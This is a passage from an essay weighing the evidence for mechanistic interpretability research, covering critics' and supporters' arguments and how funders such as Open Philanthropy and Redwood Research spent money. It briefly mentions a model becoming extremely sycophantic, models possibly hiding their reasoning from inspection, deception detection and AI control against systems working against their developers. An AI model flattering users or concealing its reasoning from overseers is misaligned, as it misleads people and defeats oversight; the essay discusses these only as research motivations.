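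He also worried about moving to larger models too soon. He thought that as models grow, their most interpretable parts get easier to understand while their least interpretable parts get harder, and that researchers should in some sense be aiming for the harder parts. Someone who studied the most interpretable examples at each size would then see steady progress while the overall problem got worse. This threatens the scaling claim. It also threatens the usefulness claim, because a model's most dangerous abilities may not be in its readable parts.

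The best reply to this warning came in October 2026, with Cammarata's preliminary evidence that most neurons are readable, even in very large models. If that holds up, the readable neurons are not just a few hand-picked examples. The hard part could still be understanding how neurons work together, which those figures don't measure.

### Models could have been a mess

In the debate with Greenblatt and colleagues, Nanda argued that models could have been a complete mess inside, with nothing like an induction head or the "French neuron", which is active on French text. He thought induction heads ruled out the possibility that models are completely incomprehensible, and that they might also count against the opposite extreme, in which everything is clean and sparse.

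This is a strong argument for the existence claim, and the sceptics agreed that trained models have more structure than random ones. But they doubted that the neurons' labels captured that structure. Perhaps the French neuron does "something inexplicable, but only in cases where the text is in French". A model has several such neurons, and they can't all be doing the same job, so their labels may leave out much of what makes each one useful.

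Nanda then suggested that superposition might be causing the mess, in which case better tools could clear it up. One of the sceptics called this coherent but said it needed "a totally different justification" from the claim that current results look promising. I think this is the most important point in the exchange for anyone revising their views based on the early results.

Anyone who counts the good results as evidence of tractability needs separate evidence before dismissing the bad ones as fixable. The 2026 findings make that evidence harder to provide, because if most neurons in language models are already readable, superposition among neurons is less likely to be the cause of the gaps in the explanations.

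By July 2025 Nanda had lowered his ambitions. He told 80,000 Hours that the modular-addition result had particularly inspired him, because it suggested people might be able to understand everything important in a model. He had always seen a good chance of failure, and he still thought it had been right to find out how far the work could go. But he had gone from seeing a low chance of "an incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance of a medium one. His earlier position didn't depend on the small models greatly raising the odds of success, since even a modest chance of fully understanding advanced AI could be worth pursuing.

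### Toy problems and easy tasks

Casper argued in 2023 that researchers could have tried several toy tasks and kept whichever worked, since they hadn't explained how they chose their tasks and none seemed especially important for safety. The tasks also had simple solutions that a person could guess. People use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to write a program for, so Casper didn't expect serious failures to have such simple causes. He thought toy tasks let researchers avoid the hard part of the work, which was coming up with hypotheses.

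He also warned against being too impressed by a circuit that performs a task. Deleting the weights that don't help with a task can itself train a network to do it, so searching for the responsible parts may partly create the circuit. In Bayesian terms, this raises the probability of an apparent success when H is false.

Casper criticized the claims about scaling and usefulness. He thought the work on curve circuits and modular addition left little doubt about how those networks operated. Later in 2023, on the AXRP podcast, he said he would never argue that basic discoveries about networks weren't useful, but that he put more emphasis on finding and fixing bugs.

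Stephen Casper objected that interpretability researchers choose the tasks they explain. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn partly answered him by succeeding on challenges he had set, but the networks in those challenges were tiny. The studies of Chinchilla and Claude used ordinary large models, although the researchers again chose which behaviours to explain.

In a comment on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), Greenblatt suggested a standard that would avoid the problem. Under it, researchers should be able to explain 90% of what training had put into almost any randomly selected part of a model. He called the existing explanations "extremely cherry picked", and guessed that recovering half the loss from the curve detectors amounted to well under 10% by this measure, because the last improvements in loss take the most training. Decent results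 on random parts would have made him much more optimistic, even if they took enormous labour. The 2026 neuron studies come closest to this standard, since they report what share of neurons the researchers could label, but a short label explains far less than 90% of what training put into a neuron.

### Whether other methods would serve better

Segerie reviewed 20 ways that Nanda thought interpretability might reduce risk, and argued that almost all of these purposes would be easier to achieve without it. One was predicting what future systems will do, but researchers discovered grokking, for example, by watching accuracy, and only afterwards explained it by looking inside the network. Another was detecting deception, but a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan to find. A feature for guns could also belong either to a dangerous model or to one that is good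 at recognising danger.

These objections concern the usefulness claim, and they would stand even if every small-model explanation were perfect. Potts, who supports the field, conceded much of this in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, and in August 2025 still had no success story in safety to cite. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody found a circuit responsible for the sycophancy.

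Ngo replied to Segerie that scientists can rarely foresee what their discoveries will be good for, citing electricity and Galileo's astronomy. He later made the same argument to DeepMind's team. Ngo considered interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning and thought that was reason enough to do it, though he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it.

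Pointing to electricity and astronomy is a good answer to anyone who demands a named application in advance. It is a weaker reason to expect one, because those examples are cherry-picked too. People remember them because they proved useful, and have mostly forgotten the lines of research that didn't.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, gave a more specific defence. He hoped interpretability would create new tools for other safety methods. For example, if researchers could automatically identify the consideration that a model's decision depends on, they could construct situations where that consideration changes and see whether the model still decides correctly. But Shah had become less excited about manual circuit analysis of algorithmic tasks, because researchers were using the same well-tested techniques each time. He wanted more practical tasks, partly because people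 who don't really understand a model will fail at them.

Successful research could also do harm by helping companies build more capable AI. Nanda told AXRP that this was his best guess for how his work might harm the world. Segerie had the same worry in 2023, but in a later review of his post he decided he had probably been wrong. He also admitted that he had been too confident that autoencoders would make little progress and too dismissive of the value of understanding. He still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat the alternatives at a practical goal on a non-toy model.

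### Explaining a complex system from its parts

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the approach starts at the wrong level. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, but an explanation a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph long. An explanation that compressed will lose the edge cases, where many of the risks are. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach Hendrycks had helped develop.

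Critics also pointed to the field's record, including images that supposedly showed what a neuron detects and the months of interpretability work on Chinchilla. Some of their examples are weak evidence against circuit research. Saliency maps, for instance, highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most, but they don't reverse-engineer an algorithm.

The argument is mainly about scaling, but Hendrycks and Hiscott also question the assumption that AI reasoning consists of specific processes people can grasp. The early results contradict the strongest version of that doubt, since researchers found such processes and used them to predict the effects of interventions. The point about edge cases is harder to answer, because the indirect-object circuit explains why GPT-2 small usually picks the right name but is much less help in explaining its errors.

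Potts responds to such pessimism by noting that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and argues that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Nobody designed the algorithms inside a network, but researchers can record and change every activation, which no biologist can do with a brain.

An explanation also doesn't have to be short enough for one person to absorb. Greenblatt estimated that a good account of a trillion-parameter model would be at most a thousand times shorter than the model, which means at least 200,000 pages. People would have to search or query it, as they do with other large bodies of knowledge. Whether that counts as understanding depends less on the explanation's length than on whether its errors make the answers unreliable.

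Dmitry Vaintrob's *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* draws a more hopeful conclusion from an analogy with physics. An engineer can analyse a bridge as a set of rods without modelling the crystals in the steel, because those details affect the bridge only through a few properties such as strain and heat. If networks separate into levels in a similar way, low-level parts such as induction heads might affect deception only through higher-level behaviours. Only a few of these behaviours might be active for each word, and checking them could take few resources.

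Vaintrob also answered the objection that a model could hide its thoughts with something like encryption. He wrote that this is possible in principle, but that training produces a special class of programs that needn't resemble the worst case. He called these stories "plausible myths" and didn't consider any of them more than 50% likely. They are enough to refute the claim that interpretability will almost certainly fail, but they aren't evidence that it will succeed.

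### Whether the understanding will come in time

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was among the most optimistic. In April 2025 he wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track. He would "bet strongly" that within 5–10 years interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models. He acknowledged a gap between theory and practical value. He also thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the 30 million or so features Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet were at most about 3% of the total.

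But Amodei thought AI might be a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, several years before he expected interpretability to provide an MRI for AI models. He therefore described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and Amodei hoped that export controls on chips could give researchers another year or two.

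If people need to reverse-engineer large networks before the most dangerous models exist, the hypothesis that matters is that they will do it in time. Someone could doubt this and still be certain that they will eventually succeed. The small-model results are very weak evidence about how quickly it can be done. Vaintrob considered this concern about timing the most important objection to interpretability and the one he sympathized with most.

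The main statements from 2026 support different conclusions. Amodei had written that the vast majority of neurons were an incoherent mixture of concepts. If Cammarata is right that most are readable, the field was closer to its goal than Amodei thought. But Lindsey's December update describes Anthropic's team moving away from full understanding and towards work that could help within 18 months. This makes sense for people who doubt that complete explanations will arrive in time, whether or not they think the methods will eventually scale. Faster AI progress leaves less time for the research but also supplies the automated researchers Christiano was counting on, and it is still unclear which effect is larger.

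## What funders paid for, and when

Funders had committed money to interpretability before any of the four results was public, so they must have based the first grants on something else, such as the earlier work on vision models, arguments like Olah's, or confidence in particular people. The results could still affect how grantees spent the money and whether funders gave more.

### The 2021 call for proposals

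Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million per project over at most two years. Interpretability was one of four research directions, along with measuring risks, improving human feedback and making AI systems truthful. Open Philanthropy was particularly interested in proposals for scaling mechanistic interpretability to larger models. It published the call in late October 2021 with a deadline of 10 January 2022, later extended by a week. Elhage and colleagues published their framework in December, so applicants had only a few weeks to build on it. The awards date from April 2022, after both papers on induction heads had come out, so reviewers had more time to take this work into account.

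Open Philanthropy's terms suited an uncertain bet. Grantees had to report progress every six months. It would not renew the grants, but it might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for larger and longer ones. Applicants also had to explain how success would reduce the chance of AI systems taking power from people. In effect, they had to argue for the usefulness claim, but most of the proposal was supposed to be about the research itself.

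Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) gives a total of $16,604,737 for 24 recipients. Six of them won grants for interpretability:

- David Bau (Northeastern University)
- Yonatan Belinkov (Technion)
- Eugene Belilovsky (Concordia University)
- Ruth Fong (Princeton)
- Surya Ganguli (Stanford)
- Roger Grosse (University of Toronto)

Good Ventures doesn't break the total down by direction. If these six received the average of about $690,000 each, interpretability got roughly $4.2 million, or a quarter of the money. An older list from Open Philanthropy has the same names except Belinkov's, and its total is about $900,000 lower, so Belinkov's grant may have been close to the $1 million limit, unless other amounts also changed.

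### Who paid for the four results

Anthropic paid for the work on induction heads and superposition. Redwood Research, which produced the indirect-object paper, got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy grants. The modular-addition paper began as an independent project by Nanda. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and the paper's last author, joined after Nanda had done the core research and mainly advised on the write-up.

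| Date | Money | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | First large grant to Redwood | |
| October 2021 | Open Philanthropy publishes its call | |
| December 2021 | | Induction heads in two-layer models |
| January 2022 | Proposals due | |
| March 2022 | | Induction heads in 34 models |
| April 2022 | Awards from the call | |
| 2022 | Second large grant to Redwood | |
| September 2022 | | Superposition in toy networks |
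| November 2022 | | Indirect-object circuit |
| December 2022 | | Causal scrubbing |
| January 2023 | | Modular addition |

Large philanthropic grants clearly paid for only one of the four papers, and the funder made the first of those grants about a year before that paper appeared.

### Redwood's grants

Open Philanthropy gave Redwood about $10 million in 2021 and a similar amount in 2022. Other donors brought the total to roughly $21 million. About a third of this went to Constellation, a shared office that also housed staff from other organisations, which left around $14 million for Redwood's own work.

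Redwood had almost no track record when it received its first grant. In its first project, begun in mid-2021, the team tried to build a classifier that would reliably stop a language model from continuing a piece of fan fiction with a description of someone getting hurt. People searched for examples that fooled the classifier, and the researchers retrained it on them. The project did not involve interpretability, so the first grant was at best a bet on the founders and on this general kind of research.

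Redwood took up interpretability at the end of that year. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (January 2026), Shlegeris and Greenblatt say that Anthropic had shared the unpublished work that became *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and that Redwood thought the direction looked promising. Shlegeris also thought it would suit his mathematical strengths, and Christiano, who sat on Redwood's board, considered it a reasonable idea. This is the clearest case of an early result affecting how money was spent, although the funder had not earmarked the money for interpretability.

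It is harder to tell whether the second grant was a response to results. Redwood didn't publish its two main interpretability results until November and December 2022, but one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives sat on Redwood's board, so the funder could have judged unpublished work in progress.

### Was it good value?

In March 2023, anonymous critics, two of them technical AI safety researchers, published an assessment of Redwood. They were impressed by the indirect-object paper but judged it no more impressive than the modular-addition paper, which they said was mainly the work of two independent researchers. They thought Redwood could have produced at least as much research of the same quality for $4–8 million over two years.

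The critics also compared Redwood with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which received about $3 million a year. They said Redwood had 3.5 times as much funding but that its output was not 3.5 times better. Their figure included funding for the shared office. Without that funding, Redwood had about $7 million a year, or 2.3 times as much as the Center. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, objected to the larger total for this reason, and the critics accepted the correction.

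Nanda called the comparison with his own paper flattering but somewhat unfair. He thought causal scrubbing was about as good as the indirect-object paper and had influenced other interpretability teams. Thomas called it Redwood's most significant output by a wide margin. The critics agreed that it was more novel and addressed an important problem, but weren't sure it would lead to a workable solution. Later events don't settle this. Causal scrubbing's discouraging scores were still valuable to a funder.

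The critics' choice of papers also favours their argument. They compared the best of Redwood's work with some of the best from academia and independent research, and acknowledged cherry-picking both. But Redwood is one organisation, while the other group includes a great many people, most of whom never produced anything as good as the modular-addition paper. A fair estimate of that paper's cost would include a share of the money spent on all the independent projects that failed, which nobody has worked out. There is no reliable cost for the indirect-object paper either, because Redwood's budget also paid for the classifier project and training programmes.

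Nanda's other objection rested on his belief that Open Philanthropy had more money than it knew how to spend, but too little time from people able to judge grants. If so, a smaller grant to Redwood would not have meant a larger one to somebody else. Steinhardt, who had advised Redwood, replied that Redwood had also used up a lot of that time, and that some excellent academics had gone without funding. He also thought the critics' way of judging output would make any ambitious research programme look bad early on.

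Both sides largely agreed that Redwood had grown too quickly. Thomas called this its most important mistake and said that staff at Open Philanthropy had warned him about it more than once. The critics' main example was a programme that brought in 30 to 50 junior people in the winter of 2022–23 to apply Redwood's interpretability methods, which Redwood itself was about to stop using.

### Why Redwood stopped

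According to the podcast, Shlegeris and Greenblatt lost confidence in interpretability because their causal scrubbing scores were much lower than they had expected, and because they came to think that the published research had implied a deeper understanding than anyone had. Greenblatt allowed that they might have read the research carelessly.

Greenblatt had meanwhile been working on a project, never published, to learn how language models with two to four layers decide whether the next word is "is" or "was". He rewrote the models as sums of terms, starting with the effects of single words, then pairs, then larger combinations, and read a lot of web text to see what each term did. He found many small heuristics that corrected one another, such as paying slightly more attention to capitalized words. He saw no clear way to write them all down, and no way to reproduce the model's predictions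 except by training another model.

This failure deserves more weight than an unpublished project normally would, because Greenblatt didn't choose an easy task. He started from a behaviour that had a relatively large effect on the model's loss, which is much closer to picking one at random. Still, he worked partly on unusual models built to simplify the mathematics, and he said his methods may have been at the wrong level of abstraction. He thought larger models would mostly be no better, but might be in some ways.

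In December 2022, during a week's break in the training programme, Shlegeris questioned whether the whole approach made sense. He and Greenblatt also went through the possible uses of interpretability one at a time. They recall that most of these uses had an easier first step that didn't involve producing an explanation people could understand. They spent the first half of 2023 looking for problems where access to a model's internals would give them an advantage, and kept finding that the simplest methods worked best. Redwood then moved to AI control, which tries to prevent AI systems from doing serious damage even if they are working against their developers. Its first control project took two or three people about four months.

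So the organisation behind the indirect-object paper, one of the four results, was losing confidence in the field within weeks of publishing it. Outsiders could read the paper as a sign of progress, but the people losing confidence had also seen the failed projects.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt blamed themselves as well as the field. Greenblatt thought they had made many of their mistakes because they weren't yet very good researchers, and Shlegeris thought they should have run quick, simple experiments instead of trying to develop one method for everything. Both also thought they were more inclined than people like Nanda to dwell on what a project had failed to do. Greenblatt wondered whether Redwood had since overcorrected and become too reluctant to try ambitious research.

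### Where the money went next

Funders kept supporting interpretability after Redwood left the field. Open Philanthropy later gave $737,000 over two years to a group led by Atticus Geiger for interpretability research, course materials and a mentorship programme. But by 2025 Open Philanthropy had changed what it asked for.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* closed to most applicants in April 2025. The funder planned to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 research areas, and more if the proposals were good enough. Seven of the areas came under "model transparency", but only one of these was among the funder's favourites. It covered practical applications, such as steering models or finding inputs that make them misbehave. Open Philanthropy explained that real-world uses had been limited and that there were few known cases where interpretability beat black-box methods.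 In 2021 it had wanted mechanistic understanding, preferably of larger models, but it now mainly wanted evidence that interpretability was useful.

Open Philanthropy's list still included more basic work, such as benchmarks for comparing interpretability methods and new ways to find features, preferably using ideas other than sparse autoencoders. It also included toy models, provided that they captured some real difficulty in understanding the most capable systems. But the bar was high for work on designing more transparent architectures, the area in which OpenAI published its weight-sparse transformers later that year. Open Philanthropy said that the list leaned towards topics its evaluators knew well, so a low ranking was only weak evidence against an idea.

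In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, made a more specific offer of $300,000 to $1 million per project for interpretability research aimed at deception in AI systems. It too started from a safety problem and asked what interpretability could do about it.

Some of the largest interpretability teams now work at companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the teams' budgets are mostly not public. Investors have also funded interpretability as a business. Two employees of Goodfire, Cammarata's company, discussed its Series B, a later round of investment, on the podcast Latent Space. The round shows that investors expect somebody to pay for the company's work. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because customers may want interpretability to fix errors or make their products more capable.

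### A less neglected field

In a 2025 80,000 Hours interview with Nanda, Wiblin said the field had grown from probably a handful of people five years earlier to potentially hundreds. That makes it much less neglected. Suppose the field grew from 10 people to 300. One more researcher would have increased its resources by 10% at the start, but would increase them by only 0.33% now. If each percentage increase still solves the same share of the problem, the extra researcher achieves a thirtieth as much as before. To be as worth funding as it was then, the work would have to look 30 times better on importance and tractability combined.

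The early results may have raised estimates of tractability, though hardly thirtyfold. They also attracted more people, which made the field less neglected. The next dollar can therefore be less valuable even when a success has made the field more promising.

A count of everyone in interpretability is a crude measure, though, because it depends heavily on how the field is defined. Sparse autoencoder research needed little extra funding in 2024, but work on completely explaining ordinary language models may have become more neglected since then, now that the two best-known teams have turned to more immediate uses. Greenblatt complained in the podcast that AI safety has too few different ambitious bets, and that people have already worked for a long time on the ones it has, where extra labour may not help much. On that view, a funder should ask how many people are trying a particular approach,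 not how many call themselves interpretability researchers.

Good applicants may also still be short of money. The UK government's AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for the first round of its Alignment Project and funded 60. The round covered many kinds of alignment research, so these figures are weak evidence about interpretability alone. The shortage also seems less severe when measured against the shortlist, since reviewers shortlisted only 101 proposals and funded more than half of them.

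### What weak evidence can pay for

A funder can reasonably pay for a small project on evidence that would not justify a large one. Suppose a full research programme costs $100 million. If interpretability can be made to work at scale, the programme produces benefits the funder values at $400 million. If it can't, the programme produces nothing. (All the amounts here are invented.) With probability *p* that it works, the expected gain is

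400*p* − 100

in millions of dollars. The programme is worth paying for only if *p* is above 25%.

The funder could instead spend $2 million on a test first, and pay for the programme only if the test succeeds. Say that the test succeeds 80% of the time if interpretability can work at scale and 20% of the time if it can't. The expected gain is then

0.8*p* × 400 − [0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)] × 100 − 2 = 260*p* − 22

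which is positive whenever *p* is above about 8.5%. Between 8.5% and 25%, the exploratory grant is a good idea and the full programme is not.

The worked example in the previous section started at 20% and rose by different amounts depending on how researchers had chosen what to explain. The same probabilities give these results:

| Evidence so far | *p* | Pay for the programme now | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
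| None | 20% | −$20 million | +$30 million |
| One success on an easy behaviour | 23% | −$8 million | +$38 million |
| One success on a random behaviour | 43% | +$72 million | +$90 million |
| Three successes on random behaviours | 87% | +$248 million | +$246 million |

In the last row, the funder would pay for the programme even if the test failed, so the test wastes $2 million. In the first row, a test is worthwhile even before any success. A funder in October 2021 therefore didn't need the four results to justify grants of up to $1 million. One easy success afterwards was not enough to justify a programme a hundred times larger.

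But the test has to be informative. Suppose the $2 million pays for one more explanation of an easy behaviour, which would succeed 95% of the time if interpretability can work at scale and 80% of the time if it can't. At 23%, the gain from testing first falls from $38 million to about $2 million, because a success would barely change the funder's mind. Causal scrubbing and Greenblatt's attempt on "is" and "was" were better tests because they could easily have gone badly, and both did go badly.

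Testing also takes time. If a two-year delay halved the value of the programme, testing first would be worth about $1 million at a 23% chance of success. At a 43% chance, it would be worth $21 million, compared with $72 million for starting at once. Someone who expects very powerful AI soon therefore has a reason to skip the small grants, but only if they already think success is fairly likely.

By this reasoning, the terms of the 2021 call were about right: small grants, regular reports and the chance of more money for those who did well. Redwood's funding produced a clear but discouraging answer, but it is harder to defend as a test of interpretability because the amount was closer to the price of a programme. Shlegeris himself thinks Redwood should have begun with a project of about a month.
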